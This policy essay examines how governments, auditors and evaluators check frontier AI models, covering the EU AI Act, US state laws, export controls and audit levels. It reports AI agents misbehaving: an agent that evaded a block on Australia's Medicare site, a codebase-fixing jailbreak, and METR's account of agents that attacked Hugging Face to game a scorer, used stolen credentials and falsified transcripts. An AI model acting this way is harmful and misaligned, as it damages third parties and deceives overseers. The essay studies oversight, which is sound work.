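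None of this would help the hospital official much with her purchase. When the government renamed AISI in February 2025, it told the institute to focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech (DSIT, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). Whether a model can take over a company's network has little bearing on whether it will leave an allergy out of a patient's summary. Neither institute is responsible for testing that, so she would need someone else to do it.

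### When the government knows more

Nuclear weapons are one field in which the government knows more than AI companies about what is dangerous. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, knows which details would help someone build one, and much of that knowledge is classified. A developer can see what people ask its chatbot but may not recognise a dangerous question. If its staff guess too cautiously, the model will refuse to help students and power station engineers.

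Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began working together on nuclear risks from AI in 2024. The agency's experts drew up a list of warning signs that they could share with the company, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the classifier had been right 96 percent of the time in preliminary tests and was already running on Claude. The NNSA worries most about determined people who disguise their questions, and preliminary tests are weak evidence that the classifier would catch them.

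The arrangement gave Anthropic a useful part of the NNSA's knowledge without revealing the classified information behind it. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, the experts turned knowledge that was hard to pass on into a list that engineers could apply. Each side still has to trust the other, because Anthropic cannot check the classified reasons for the list, and the NNSA depends on Anthropic to keep the classifier running and to notice when it fails.

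### Are the testers too dependent on the developers?

Critics of voluntary testing argue that the developer decides which version of a model the institute gets, when it arrives and which safeguards are removed, and can stop cooperating. They add that an institute that needs next year's model has a reason to be lenient about this year's, and that the public will never hear about a test that a company refused to allow.

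AISI's record suggests that its dependence on developers has not silenced it. It has published unflattering findings about OpenAI, Anthropic and itself. So far, American politicians have done more visible damage to CAISI's independence than developers have. CAISI went quiet on the administration's orders, while OpenAI, according to the Associated Press, was asking policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

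The institutes' lack of power may help them get access. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that a company will tell more to someone who can only advise it than to someone who can overrule it. AISI cannot block a release, so a developer that cooperates risks some bad publicity but gets free testing from skilled attackers. If governments began using the results to keep models off the market, developers would have more to lose from an honest test and might stop cooperating. Institutes would then need legal powers to get the access that developers now give voluntarily.

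Tests of models with downloadable weights also help estimate what governments gain from developers' cooperation. AISI can test these models without anyone's permission, and in July it found that two recent ones matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A government that lost its access to the leading developers would therefore still learn roughly what their models could do, but about half a year late. That delay would matter because models improved quickly in 2026. AISI published its first results on Mythos Preview in April, and by December the newest models could solve all of its cyber ranges.

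No law had yet produced findings as detailed as AISI's, although the European Union has powers to demand access. That is a good reason to keep the voluntary agreements, but not to rely on them alone, because they cover only willing companies. AISI publicly lists partnerships with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but none with xAI, whose Grok model is on the Pentagon's portal.

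## What can governments demand or forbid by law?

A developer may refuse to let AISI test its model, but it cannot lawfully ignore a formal request from the European Commission. The Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report on their models. The US government has no such statute, but in June 2026 its directive led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every user. Officials need information to make good use of a power to stop a product, because otherwise they can only guess whether stopping it will prevent harm.

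### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10¹⁵ calculations a second, would reach that threshold in about 12 days. The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office can check the developer's compliance in stages.

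The office can begin with an informal discussion. Under Article 91, the Commission can then formally request the documents that the Act requires the developer to keep, along with any other information it needs to judge compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline, and warn the developer of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If the answers are not enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can demand access through the developer's interface or by other suitable technical means, including source code. The article does not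 mention weights, so a developer might argue that it never has to provide white-box access. The Commission could reply that other suitable technical means include whatever the evaluation requires.

Under Article 93, the Commission can also require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses any of these demands can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion.

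The Commission can ask a developer for information without proof of a fault, which defendants needed when they sought the source code of DNA programs. It can also fine a developer that misleads it, whereas vendors could leave parts of the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet blank without penalty. But even full answers will be of little use unless the Commission has specialists who can interpret them.

### What California and New York require

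California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the comparison below comes from *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), which found the two laws' provisions on internal use nearly identical.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
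|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold for a frontier model | More than 10²⁶ calculations in training | The same |
| Revenue threshold for a "large" developer | More than $500 million a year | The same |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Every quarter | Every quarter |
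| Registration | None | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, renewed every two years |

Both states require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to review it every year. Developers must also publish a report before releasing a new frontier model. The quarterly summaries go only to state officials, who may pass them to other public bodies. A federal hospital might therefore eventually benefit from a summary, but it has no right to see one.

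The computing threshold is ten times the European one. A young company that had raised billions from investors but earned little revenue could exceed the threshold and still avoid the duties of a large developer.

The reporting deadlines are less demanding than they look because California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Other incidents count only if they involve harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases such a risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The OpenAI agent's entry into Australia's Medicare website probably doesn't qualify, because the agent evaded a block on a website that didn't belong to its developer, and nobody was hurt.

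An Australian law with the same deadlines, but a definition broad enough to cover the intrusion, would have led to an earlier warning. OpenAI knew of the intrusion for at least 29 days before emailing Services Australia, so a 15-day limit would have brought the warning forward by at least 14 days, and a 72-hour limit by at least 26. Neither limit would have helped during the weeks before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done, so a law that relies on reporting also needs to require companies to look for incidents.

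### Can a regulator ask about a system it does not know exists?

Customers, researchers and competitors can examine a model once a company releases it, but not while only the company's own staff use it. Kwon and Casper argue that this disrupts the normal order of enforcement, in which a regulator establishes that the law covers an activity, demands information about it, and then decides whether the company has complied. Jurisdiction over an internal system depends on facts such as how much computing its training took, what it can do and how the company uses it, but the regulator may have no right to demand those facts until it has established jurisdiction.

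A company's internal AI systems can be riskier than the versions customers get. Companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which they have not trained to refuse requests. An internal agent may also be able to change the company's code, start training runs or give instructions to other AI systems.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that senators introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and weights, but only from developers it already knew about. The bill would also forbid developers to deploy a model without complying, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. So a developer could use a powerful system internally for years without triggering the ban.

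The argument is weaker against the state laws. Officials will be able to use New York's register to identify which large developers to question, and New York and California both require those developers to report on internal use without waiting for a request. Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are also easy to identify without a register, since few companies can afford the computing and those that can usually advertise their models.

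Officials will have more trouble finding out which systems these companies run. A company may have dozens of internal versions of a model, and New York's register does not list them. Both laws tell developers to review their risk assessments before they use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Developers also decide when they have changed a model enough to require a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March its abilities may be quite different, even though the company judged each change too small to report.

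Even when filed on time, a quarterly summary is only the company's description of its own assessment. Neither state gives officials the underlying test results or a way to check the summary's accuracy. SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers, which may reveal some omissions.

The European position is less certain. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and according to a recital, a model built into such a system should count as on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models used for internal work in the EU, though nobody has tested this, and an agent that runs only in San Francisco might not be covered. The EU's code of practice also requires its most detailed reports only when a developer places a model on the market. For a purely internal system, the Commission would mainly receive the developer's general safety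 framework and reports of serious incidents.

So a regulator can escape the circle if the law makes developers identify themselves and describe their internal systems before anyone asks. No law in the comparison yet gives officials a reliable way to check those descriptions. Article 92 of the AI Act comes closest, but only for models that the Act covers.

### How Anthropic came to switch off two models

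Export control law lets the US Commerce Department require a licence before sensitive technology goes to foreigners. Giving it to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. Governments developed these controls mainly for weapons and equipment, but in June 2026 the department applied them to models that Anthropic had just released.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against cyber misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a directive to suspend access by all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

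The letter gave no specific details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials gave the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak that got past Fable 5's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, and nobody could yet make a model completely resistant to narrow ones.

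Anthropic published more details at the end of the month in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had used the technique to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit one. The government acted after it learned of their report. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit, including its older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

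Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July, 19 days after going offline.

The department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to let them test the safeguards. It also promised to tell them about serious jailbreaks, assign technical staff to help government testers and provide computing power for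 their work. The government had obtained much of what a disclosure law could have required by stopping a product. But the commitments cover only one company, and Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

### What could officials verify in June?

Officials could easily have confirmed that the technique worked, because anyone with an account could try the prompt. To decide whether it was dangerous, they also had to know whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere. They could have checked by running the same prompts on other public models, which takes only black-box access and a few capable testers. The Commerce Department had such testers in CAISI. According to Anthropic, they later examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

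If a much weaker model can write the same exploit, the demonstration is almost no evidence that Fable 5's safeguards had failed to block its most dangerous abilities. Officials would have seen the same result whether or not those abilities were exposed.

There is a reasonable case for acting first. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and a company that finds one gap may have missed others. A real failure could have given criminals a tool for attacking hospitals and banks before any committee finished its tests. But switching the model off also disrupted legitimate use, and Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to it. A shorter or narrower restriction, with a date for reviewing the evidence, would have given officials time to run the comparison with less disruption.

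Nearly all of this account comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back. Officials may have had classified information that they did not share with the company. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* criticizes the administration for giving little or no justification. Without one, outsiders cannot tell a well-founded emergency order from a mistake.

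Part of the difficulty was that nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The next table applies the scale to the Amazon finding.

| Criterion | How the Amazon finding would probably score |
|---|---|
| How far does it take a user beyond existing tools? | Low, because weaker models could do the same |
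| How many kinds of attack does it help with? | Low, if Anthropic is right that it was narrow |
| How easily can someone turn it into an attack? | Uncertain, because the prompt was simple but exposed only minor flaws |
| How easily can someone discover it? | Probably high, because programmers often ask models to fix code |

Someone still has to decide how to combine the scores. If officials adopt the scale unchanged, the companies they supervise will have decided what counts as an emergency. The government could avoid that by having its own testers set the thresholds and try the scale on past cases.

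The legal basis is also unsettled. The news site SAN reports that a company that lost access sued over what export control law covers. The answer is unclear because customers of a hosted model receive its answers but never its weights. The suit did not raise free speech, although many people compared the directive with the government's attempt in the 1990s to treat encryption software as a weapon. A student, Daniel Bernstein, challenged those rules, and a federal judge held that computer code is speech. The government relaxed the rules before the case produced a final appellate ruling. Some legal scholars, including Alan Rozenshtein, see no reason to extend the same protection automatically to model weights.

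### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, ten days before the directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It gave agencies 60 days to design a framework for examining frontier models before their release. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains the procedure.

A developer submits its model for evaluation, and government testers measure its cyber abilities with a classified benchmark. If the model reaches a threshold, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) can designate it a "covered frontier model". The developer then gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order contains no criteria for choosing them.

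Trump's AI executive order seeks 30 days of government access to frontier models, or about 21 working days. That is roughly the minimum that the EU's code of practice recommends for outside evaluators and several times what evaluators had with earlier Claude models. An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days, and one early version would have made the process mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

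When the threshold for reviewing a model is classified, the government knows it but developers do not, so they cannot tell in advance whether their models will cross it. The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, but it could still publish the general level of ability that triggers a review so that developers could plan for it.

Section 3 of the order also states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or advance approval of new models. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* treats this as one of the order's most notable features. On paper, a developer can decline to take part and release its model whenever it likes.

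### Who chose GPT-5.6's first users?

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 widely on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Instead, it gave the model to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" when he announced it.

SAN reports that the request came from the White House's cyber and science offices. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick personally pressed Altman to get other agencies' agreement before even the limited launch. SAN, citing The Guardian, also reports that the government was approving access "customer by customer". On 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad release.

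In July the government's role apparently extended to deciding which organisations could join two programmes for sharing powerful cyber models, Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relays this claim from a CNBC report based on two unnamed sources. In April, Anthropic alone had decided which companies would get Mythos Preview first, so this was a considerable transfer of authority to the state.

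Officials have knowledge that is useful for this decision and that OpenAI cannot easily obtain. Intelligence agencies may know, for example, that a foreign service has penetrated a company, or that a small utility runs equipment a hostile state has been studying. It is less clear what officials knew about GPT-5.6 itself. OpenAI had shown them the model's capabilities, but the new framework meant to set the procedure for such reviews was not due until August. Officials may have had good reasons to restrict the model in June and release it in July, but they published no threshold that anyone could use to check either decision.

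### Voluntary testing or a licence?

The White House says that participation is voluntary and that companies decide when to release their models. The order's text supports this. OpenAI also agreed to the limited launch, and no official has claimed a legal power to approve GPT-5.6.

Critics answer that companies had just seen what could happen to Fable 5. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that a request is voluntary in name only when the government has recently punished another company. He worries that a president could use the same influence to favour a firm in which his family had invested, or to give one political party early access to a model before an election. Conner's think tank opposes the Trump administration, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026)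 also calls the arrangement a de facto system of approval.

A rough calculation shows why a company might comply. OpenAI waited 12 days for permission to launch broadly, and Anthropic's models were offline for 19. If a day of delay costs as much as a day offline, waiting is better when the company sees more than a 63 percent chance (12 divided by 19) that launching without permission will lead to a similar shutdown. Losing a product that customers already depend on probably costs more per day than launching late, so a much smaller chance could be enough. A company that believed officials might act could therefore comply without being threatened.

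The threat later became more explicit. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, is now vice chair of the White House's AI task force. According to the Cato Institute, he has said that the government will probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". His statement and the approvals are strong evidence that the largest developers no longer make release decisions entirely on their own. The government still has less power than it would under an ordinary licensing system, because a company could release its model and challenge any later restriction in court. Its power is also less predictable, because a licensing system would have published conditions, a deadline and a right of appeal.

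Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) raises the separate objection that such restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. This objection matters most when a foreign model has the same abilities, because users can switch to it and the restriction then provides little protection.

Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, on the condition that the government must disclose its reasons and courts can review the decision. Unlike the June directive, either proposal would force officials to state what they know about a model.

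### The framework nobody outside may read

An official said in early August that the administration had finished the framework (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups called for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the big companies had read the rules while open-source developers had largely been left out. A small developer might then have to prepare its model for a review whose rules only its larger competitors knew.

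The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article in the legal journal Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who can see it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because a secret American rule could end AISI's early access to models, and British ministers might not know why.

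Responsibility for AI policy has moved closer to the president. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". It is supposed to consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Later that month the Cato Institute complained that it was still unclear which agency would judge whether companies were keeping their commitments.

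The most recent progress has been on a separate, voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates for carrying it out. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Those controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia.

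## Can auditors or company staff do the checking for the state?

A government without enough specialists can have others check AI models. Under the White House accord, for instance, the companies will hire the auditors. Regulators in aviation, banking and nuclear power have far more experience of delegating checks, and some of that delegation went badly wrong.

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

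The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some employees of aircraft manufacturers to approve designs on the agency's behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than an official could, but the manufacturers pay them.

The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on. In late 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification items, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. Three years later it had delegated 79 of 91, and by March 2017 all of them. One item was MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but late in the process delegated final approval to Boeing.

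MCAS compensated for the way the MAX's larger engines affected its stability, and it relied on only one of two sensors. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes how, when that sensor failed on Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018, MCAS pushed the plane's nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it. The crash killed all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a similar failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 and killed 157 more.

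Early in the project, Boeing indicated that its MCAS software would not activate often, so the FAA did not review it in detail. In 2016 Boeing made the software more powerful but filed no documents about the change, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved the level of pilot training did not.

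Boeing also withheld its revised assessment of the danger, which concluded that a pilot who took more than 10 seconds to react could not regain control. In line with federal guidelines, Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 in a simulator. The House committee found that the rules did not require Boeing to share that result, Business Jet Traveler reported.

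FAA certification engineers began a detailed review of MCAS only after the first crash, and the aircraft was still flying when the second happened. The Department of Transportation inspector general's report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The process was weak because it did not ensure that Boeing's delegated staff were independent enough, and its guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old aircraft models. The House committee's Democratic staff blamed regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Capture may well have played a part, but an independent official could still have missed the danger if nobody was required to report it.

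Congress changed the system in December 2020 but did not abolish it. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who do delegated work. It also allows larger fines for putting undue pressure on these employees, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. In February 2021, the FAA announced that Boeing would pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that involved allegations of such pressure. Lion Air's 2011 order of 230 aircraft was worth $22 billion, or about $96 million each, so the settlement was little more than 1 percent of the price of one aircraft.

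### Banks that measured their own risk

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors are affected. Under the older rules, a bank needed the same capital for every loan in a broad category. From 2007, German regulators let large banks estimate the risk of each loan with their own models, and a lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement. Supervisors had to approve every model first, and many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of settings.

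Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested whether the banks' estimates were honest. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, as supervisors approved the models. Suppose an engineering firm borrowed from two large banks, and both had to estimate the probability that it would default within a year. At the first bank, the estimate already determined the capital requirement. At the second, it did not, because supervisors had not yet approved the model for that loan. Both estimates covered the same firm and year, so they should have been about the same.

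Banks reported a probability of default 22 to 29 percent lower when the estimate affected their capital requirement than when it did not. If a bank whose requirement did not depend on the estimate put a firm's risk of default at 1 percent, a bank whose requirement did would typically report between 0.71 and 0.78 percent for the same firm. Yet losses on the loans with the lower estimates were similar or higher, and so were the interest rates. The banks were apparently charging borrowers for risks that they did not report to the supervisor. By a rough calculation, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent, if the requirement had reflected actual defaults.

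The comparison cannot prove that anyone meant to deceive the supervisors. But it is hard to explain as random error that the estimates were lowest where a bank gained most from a low one, for example when it was short of capital. The banks also don't seem to have lowered their estimates for existing loans when they moved those loans to the new system. The problem was worse among new loans, which suggests that the models became less accurate once money depended on them. An auditor looking for altered figures might have found nothing wrong.

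Frontier developers are in a similar position when their own tests determine which safeguards a model needs. A company can choose among several reasonable tests, prompts and thresholds, and each choice can make the model look slightly safer without anyone falsifying a result. An auditor should therefore compare what the company reports with how it behaves, as the researchers did with interest rates. If a developer reports that an agent is reliable but does not let it change its own code without human approval, the auditor should ask why.

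Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) conclude in a later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, that greater distance between banks and supervisors limits the banks' discretion. They also favour simpler measures such as a leverage ratio, which sets a minimum level of capital regardless of what the bank's models estimate. A comparable rule for AI might forbid any model from acting alone on certain hospital systems, however well it scored in its maker's tests. Such a rule would sometimes be too strict, but a company could not avoid it by choosing a more favourable test.

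### Inspectors who work at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps its own inspectors at nuclear power plants. It has traditionally assigned at least two to each site, where they have offices and can watch the control room without an appointment. Like Boeing's delegated engineers, these resident inspectors work among the company's staff and see much that a visitor would miss. But the NRC employs them, and it normally moves them within seven years so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect. Plant operators pay fees that cover much of the NRC's costs, but they cannot choose or dismiss their inspectors.

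Resident inspectors can still miss serious problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had been developing for years while NRC inspectors worked at the site. On-site inspectors help only if they know what to look for and follow up on signs of trouble. Nuclear inspectors can also check a plant against detailed technical standards, which do not yet exist for frontier models.

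### Four levels of audit

An auditor is an outsider who checks a company's claims using information the public cannot see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Higher levels cover more of the company and require more of the access described earlier, which ranges from black-box queries to full examination of the weights.

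| Level | Access the auditor needs | Time and rough cost | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of a system, its written reasoning, control over safety filters, some internal information | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that are hard to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Partial internal access, samples of training logs and data, past incidents, staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training |
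| 3, high | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception; tampered chips |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records of all computing, tests of the hardware, inspections at short notice | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

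At the first level, auditors mostly trust the company's statements. At the second, they repeat some of the company's tests and check whether it has selected favourable results from a larger set, a similar problem to the one that arose in German banking. They also check that the model customers use is the one they audited. That would help the official at the veterans' hospital, but she would still have to find out for herself how often the model leaves out an allergy.

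Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every frontier system and level 2 for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought level 1 was already achievable and level 2 would be by mid-year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be ready in 2027 if heavy investment began soon, but called both dates uncertain. Many of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would benefit from more demand for audits. They also acknowledge that their cost estimates are loose.

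The paper proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including the systems that only its staff use, and that an audit's conclusions lapse when the facts behind them change. Under that rule, the FAA's approval of MCAS would have lapsed in 2016 when Boeing made the software more powerful, provided that Boeing had to report the change.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a detailed example of outsiders checking a developer's system after something went wrong. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, arranged the investigation directly with OpenAI. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR took no payment but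 used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The agents had been taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag", as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some discovered they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages.

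METR found that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined in anyway.

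OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out what this selection might leave out, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied many more. From the extra records, they learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was the name of an agent directing much of the work, not a stage in a project as they had thought.

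They also tested whether the records were complete. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection produced well over 95 percent of the board's activity. This is good reason to think that OpenAI had not withheld a large group of agents. But OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check could not have exposed a gap that affected both.

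METR could not check several other things:

- **The model.** The investigators could not put questions to the internal model that was mainly responsible, because OpenAI had deactivated it.
- **The cause.** The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether it was part of a wider pattern.
- **The repair.** It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to prevent another attack.
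- **The integrity of the records.** Agents had been experimenting with ways to falsify their own transcripts. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained small falsified passages, and METR could not rule out subtler changes that it had failed to detect.

The transcripts were also far too long for the three investigators to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and tended to accept the point of view of the agents it was studying. One agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, the model suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the plan. METR found no sign that the model had lied to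 it, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, other than the broad scope and terms of the investigation. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where the report notes it. But METR also acknowledges that fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI alone for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash.

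METR's account of what the agents did deserves considerable trust, because the investigators could compare messages with transcripts and OpenAI kept supplying the records they requested. The account is much less useful to a government deciding whether the same thing could happen again. To find out, investigators would have to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned remedies address the cause. METR has called for such investigations, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

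### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the auditor?

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to letting them in. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment. These evaluators would have a position much like a resident inspector's, but the company could ask them to leave because they would be there at its invitation. The table compares their position with others.

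| Checker | Who chooses? | Who pays? | Who can end the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's delegated staff before the crashes | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing or the FAA |
| Resident nuclear inspector | The NRC | The NRC, largely from operators' fees | The NRC |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI and METR, by agreement | METR, with free model access from OpenAI | Either side |
| Embedded evaluator under a voluntary promise | The company, unless it gives up the choice | Depends on the terms | The company |
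| Auditor under the White House accord | The company | The company, as the auditor's client | The company |

The accord is voluntary, so a company that dismissed its auditor would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty. The deadline for hiring auditors also falls a month before the deadline for minimum standards, so auditors may start before there are agreed standards to audit against. In early December, officials and the companies were still setting dates for carrying out the accord.

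State law can deal with parts of this problem. California has turned to a registry of auditors, and Illinois to a law on audits. A registry can help customers find out who an auditor is and might let the state remove bad auditors, but a developer can still choose the most lenient one listed. A legal duty to have an audit is stronger than the accord's promise because a developer cannot escape scrutiny just by ending a contract. But if the developer can still pick the auditor and replace it the following year, the auditor has a reason to keep the developer happy.

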